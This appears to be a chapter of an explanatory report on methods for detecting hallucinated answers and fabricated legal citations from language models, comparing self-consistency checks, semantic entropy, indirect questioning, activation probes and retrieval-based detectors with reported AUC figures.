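A sentence that 15 of 20 extra answers fail to support scores 0.75 and is probably false.

In the original test of SelfCheckGPT, GPT-3 wrote Wikipedia-style passages on 238 subjects, mostly people, and annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. SelfCheckGPT's average score for each passage had a correlation with the annotators' ratings of 0.78 using 20 extra answers and 0.76 using four, so a few extra answers give most of the benefit. With 20, a passage of eight sentences needs 160 comparisons.

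Manakul and colleagues also replaced the 20 extra answers with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, which raised the correlation to 0.86.

GPT-3 is long obsolete, and newer comparisons are less favourable. Researchers usually compare detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen false answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. In *HalluSAE*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured an AUC of 0.64 for SelfCheckGPT on two sets of factual questions with Google's Gemma 2 9B, though they were promoting their own detector, discussed below.

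### Semantic entropy on five answers

Comparing wording directly can make a model look unsure when it isn't. For example, a model may divide its probability between "Saint" and "St", which mean the same thing (*Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, 2026). *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) addresses this by measuring uncertainty over meanings.

The method asks the model the same question several times and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. In the simple version that *HalluScan* (2026) describes, the share of group $k$ is its number of answers $|C_k|$ divided by the total number $K$. Semantic entropy is then

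$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{M} p_k \ln p_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{|C_k|}{K},$$

where $M$ is the number of groups.

Suppose a checker asks a model five times what the court decided in *Brown v. Colvin*, the nonexistent case from the Arizona brief. These answers are made up for illustration.

| Run | Answer | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The court sent the case back to the agency | A |
| 2 | The court remanded the case to the agency | A |
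| 3 | The case went back to the agency | A |
| 4 | The court upheld the agency's decision | B |
| 5 | The court dismissed the claim as late | C |

The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so

$$H = -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.2\ln 0.2) \approx 0.95.$$

Five answers with the same meaning would score 0, and five with different meanings would score the maximum, $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$. A score of 0.95 is 59% of that maximum, which is a good reason to look this case up early.

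The result depends on how much detail the answers contain. If the third answer had added that the agency ignored a doctor's opinion, it would imply the first two, but they would not imply it, so it would form its own group and the entropy would rise to 1.33. Narrow questions, such as who won, make scores easier to compare between cases.

A high score also doesn't show that a case is invented. A model may give five different outcomes for a real order that rarely appeared in its training data. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) notes that semantic entropy indicates uncertainty but not its cause, such as a gap in knowledge or a failure to use knowledge the model has.

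### Asking who wrote the reference

In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) adapted repeated questioning to citations. They asked six models for five books or articles on each of 200 computer science topics, or 1,000 titles per model. They searched Bing for each exact title and counted it as hallucinated if nothing came up. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with Bing on at least 99.

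The researchers compared two ways of questioning a model about its own reference.

- **Direct questions:** ask ten times whether the reference exists, and record the share of "yes" answers.
- **Indirect questions:** ask three times, in separate sessions, who wrote it. Then ask the model how much each pair of author lists overlaps, from 0% to 100%, and average the results.

The indirect method borrows from police interviews, where detectives question witnesses separately and ask them to describe what they saw. A witness can easily agree that the suspect held a gun, but if two witnesses are making up what they saw, their descriptions will probably differ. In *Mata*, Schwartz asked a direct question, "Is Varghese a real case", in the same conversation that had produced the case. Asking in new sessions who wrote the opinion and who won would have been a better test, though still no substitute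 for the clerk's answer.

For GPT-4, direct questions reached an AUC of 0.89 and indirect questions 0.88. Indirect questions did better for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, and combining both kinds gave the best results. Neither kind worked well on the smaller Llama 2 models. These models are now outdated, and nearly half of GPT-4's titles were hallucinated, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems, although the procedure can still be used with any chatbot.

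Checking whether a model names the same authors each time can fail in both directions. A model may recall a real title but not its authors, so a genuine reference looks invented. It may also give the same wrong authors every time, so an invented reference looks genuine. GPT-4 invented *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and in all three sessions attributed it to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. A composite record is especially likely to pass this test, because its real parts lead the model to the same associations each time.

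### When a model repeats its own invention

Asking a model the same question repeatedly exposes fabrications that vary between answers, but not those that stay the same. *Semantic Energy* (2025) gives the example of five wrong answers with the same meaning, which have a semantic entropy of zero, just as five correct ones would. This happens because entropy compares an answer only with the model's other possible answers, not with the facts.

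*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B gave an identical answer in all ten runs for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD, a set of reading questions. The paper proposes training models to vary their answers more when they are uncertain. *HACK* (2025) found that halving the randomness setting increased high-certainty hallucinations in Mistral models.

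Rewording a question can expose some errors that persist when the same question is repeated. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* uses "semantic illusion" to mean a wrong answer that becomes right under at least one rewording that adds no hints. A checker could therefore ask both "who won *Brown v. Colvin*?" and "did the claimant in *Brown v. Colvin* succeed?" However, some errors persist under every rewording.

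In long answers, semantic entropy is a weaker warning sign after the first fabrication in a series. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) measured it in text from four sizes of Qwen3, on claims that a web search had failed to support. Entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the fabrications that immediately followed the first, and there were nearly four times as many of these later ones as first ones.

This suggests that in a false citation, the model's uncertainty may be highest at the case name and lower at the docket number and holding, which only have to fit the name. A checker who tests only the holding might miss that uncertainty. This is a guess, because the experiment did not use court citations, but questioning the name first takes little effort.

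### A probe that reads activations

A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property, such as likely fabrication, from a model's activations. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that score each token as the model writes it. Co-author Javier Ferrando's earlier work found directions in model activations for known and unknown names.

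To get training examples, the researchers prompted models for long answers full of entities such as people, dates and citations, with some prompts about landmark court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out each entity, searched the web for it and labelled it "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The last two labels counted as hallucinated, so a genuine but obscure court order that the search missed would count as hallucinated too.

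The labels are useful but noisy. A human annotator agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50. When the researchers planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages, the labelling process detected 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

For each token $i$, the simplest probe takes the hidden state $h_i$ from a layer near the end of the model and calculates

$$p_i = \sigma(w^\top h_i + b),$$

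where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. An entity's score is the highest $p_i$ among its tokens. In "born in 2002", only the last digits may be wrong, and averaging over the whole phrase would dilute the signal.

A stronger version, the LoRA probe, also trains small additions to the model's layers. These additions can change what the model writes, so the researchers tested a penalty for departing from the original output. With this penalty, Llama 3.1 8B kept its general abilities and the probe's AUC was still 0.89 on long answers.

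The table gives AUCs for the larger Llama 3.3 70B.

| Test set | Type of answer | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench | Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA | Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH | Mathematical solutions | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The comparison's setup somewhat favours the probes. They learned from labelled examples, while semantic entropy needs none, and the researchers had to adapt it to long answers. On LongFact, the training and test labels also came from the same process, so a probe could score higher by learning that process's mistakes. The probes' lead also depends on the task. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the uncertainty of the next-token probabilities alone reached 0.94 on trivia, slightly above the simple probe's 0.92.

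Probes transferred well between models. When a LoRA probe on one of five models was tested on answers written by another, its AUC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUC on its own model's answers. A firm that uses a closed chatbot could therefore check the chatbot's text by running it through an open model with a probe, at extra cost. All the probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because small models lack the information needed to confirm some of the larger models' correct answers. Probes transferred less well between tasks. On long answers, probes trained only on trivia had AUCs about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers.

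Obeso and colleagues consider the method too unreliable for practical use. When they set the LoRA probe to wrongly flag 10% of genuine entities in long answers, it caught about 70% of the hallucinated ones. They also used it to stop Llama 3.3 70B from answering short factual questions when any token's score was too high. Settings that meaningfully reduced false answers also blocked about half of the correct ones.

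The probe also looks for invented entities, but many false citations contain none. If a brief attributes an invented holding to a real case, every name and number in the citation is real and only the link between the case and the holding is false. The researchers acknowledge this limit, although their probe sometimes flagged longer phrases, such as the fabricated detail "at his residence in San Diego" in an answer about a court case.

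### Detectors for answers based on documents

In a RAG system, a detector can also measure how far the answer departs from the retrieved passage. In *InterpDetect*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the two scores from ReDeEP, which track the model's use of the passage and of its parametric memory. They calculated the scores for each sentence with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, and trained a classifier on them. The detector flags an answer if the classifier flags any of its sentences.

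The questions came from FinQA, which covers the financial reports of large American companies. The classifier's F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, was about 75% for both Qwen's own answers and GPT-4.1 mini's. On GPT-4.1 mini's answers, the classifier made very different errors from GPT-5 acting as a judge.

| Detector | Hallucinated answers caught | Flags that were right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
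| InterpDetect | 94% | 63% | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 66% | 92% | 77% |

InterpDetect is the better first filter if a person will review the flags, and GPT-5 is better if a flag leads directly to a penalty. But other models supplied the labels used to score both detectors, and Tan and colleagues dropped answers when neither of two further judges agreed with the first label. This probably removed some of the hardest cases.

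*SEReDeEP* (Wang, 2025) combines the ReDeEP approach with semantic entropy. Measuring semantic entropy by asking every question many times is slow, so Wang trained probes to estimate it from a single hidden state. Wang then compared the estimates for the passage with those for the answer, and the estimates before each feed-forward network with those after it.

Wang reports that accuracy improved by more than 3% over ReDeEP on both test collections, RAGTruth and HalluRAG. In his detailed results for three models, however, accuracy rose by only 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points in five of the six comparisons and fell by 1.2 points in the sixth. The AUC changed by at most 0.025, and hardly at all for Llama on either collection. The extra probes may help a little, but these results hardly justify choosing Wang's method over the simpler ReDeEP.

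A detector can also depend on information that its user won't have. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment*, Li, Han and colleagues (2025) studied film questions where the retrieved material was a list of linked facts, such as a film and its release year. One of their two main scores measures how much attention the model pays to the shortest chain of facts between question and answer. They identified this chain using the correct answer, which a checker would not yet know.

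### Features for particular errors

HalluSAE goes further and claims to identify internal features for specific types of error. Like the earlier studies of Gemma and Qwen, it uses a sparse autoencoder to break hidden states down into features. Chen and colleagues first chose layers 23 to 35 of Gemma 2 9B, where the activations of false and true answers moved apart most sharply. They then calculated how much each feature favoured the wrong answer over the right one:

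$$C_i = s_i\, d_i^\top (u_{\text{wrong}} - u_{\text{correct}}).$$

Here $s_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $d_i$ is the feature's direction, and each $u$ is the direction that raises the probability of its corresponding answer's token. A positive $C_i$ means the feature pushes the model towards the error. The detector is a single classifier that uses the 100 features with the largest average effect.

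It reached an AUC of 0.93 on 360 test items from HaluEval, the collection it was trained on, and 0.80 on 4,000 items from TriviaQA. HaloScope, the best earlier method in the comparison, scored 0.84 and 0.79, so most of the advantage disappeared on unfamiliar questions. The paper gives two different accuracies, 82.8% and 85.6%, for what appears to be the same HaluEval test.

The evidence that features can distinguish types of error is weaker. Chen and colleagues examined the 50 highest-ranked features and selected four that were active mainly on hallucinations. One was associated with the wrong year "1993", one with shifted numbers, one with confusions such as Tesla for Edison, and one with swaps such as Tolkien for Rowling. The published check covers only the ten examples that activated each feature most. The HaluEval items contained only errors in numbers and names, so the experiment could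 not have found a feature for an invented holding. The detector reports only whether an answer looks false, not what type of error it contains.

These results are consistent with Kazei's failure to find a marker of confabulation in a smaller model. A classifier can separate true from false answers by combining 100 weak signals, even if no single feature marks an answer as false.

### Which citations to check first

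None of these methods has a published score on court citations comparable to a lookup's, so any ranking is provisional. A lawyer with only a chatbot can ask it in three new sessions who wrote each opinion and who won, then start by checking the cases where the answers disagree. A developer who runs an open model can use a probe, which adds almost no delay and gave the strongest results on long answers. For answers based on retrieved passages, a detector with high recall, such as InterpDetect, is a reasonable way to choose which passages a person reads first.

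A rough calculation shows what a ranking could achieve. If the LoRA probe did as well on the earlier batch of 1,000 citations, 66 of them fabricated, as on LongFact, it would catch 72% of the fabrications (about 48) and flag 10% of the genuine citations (about 93). A checker who started with these 141 would find nearly three-quarters of the fabrications after checking 14% of the citations. The 859 unflagged citations would still include about 18 fabrications, any one of which is enough for a sanction.

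The order also matters less when a lookup is quick. Checking a reference in CourtListener takes less time than asking three questions in three sessions and comparing the answers. The signals are more useful for slower work, such as searching court dockets for unpublished orders or reading long opinions.

Agrawal and colleagues concede that checking a publication index would detect false references more accurately than questioning the model. Repeated answers all come from the same weights, so they are not independent evidence. A judge who asks for a court opinion also needs the document itself.

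If no record is available to check an answer against, a low uncertainty score does not show that the answer is true. If the purchasing agent described earlier were asked five times why the committee dropped Northfield, it would probably read the same false note and give the same answer each time, so the semantic entropy would be zero.
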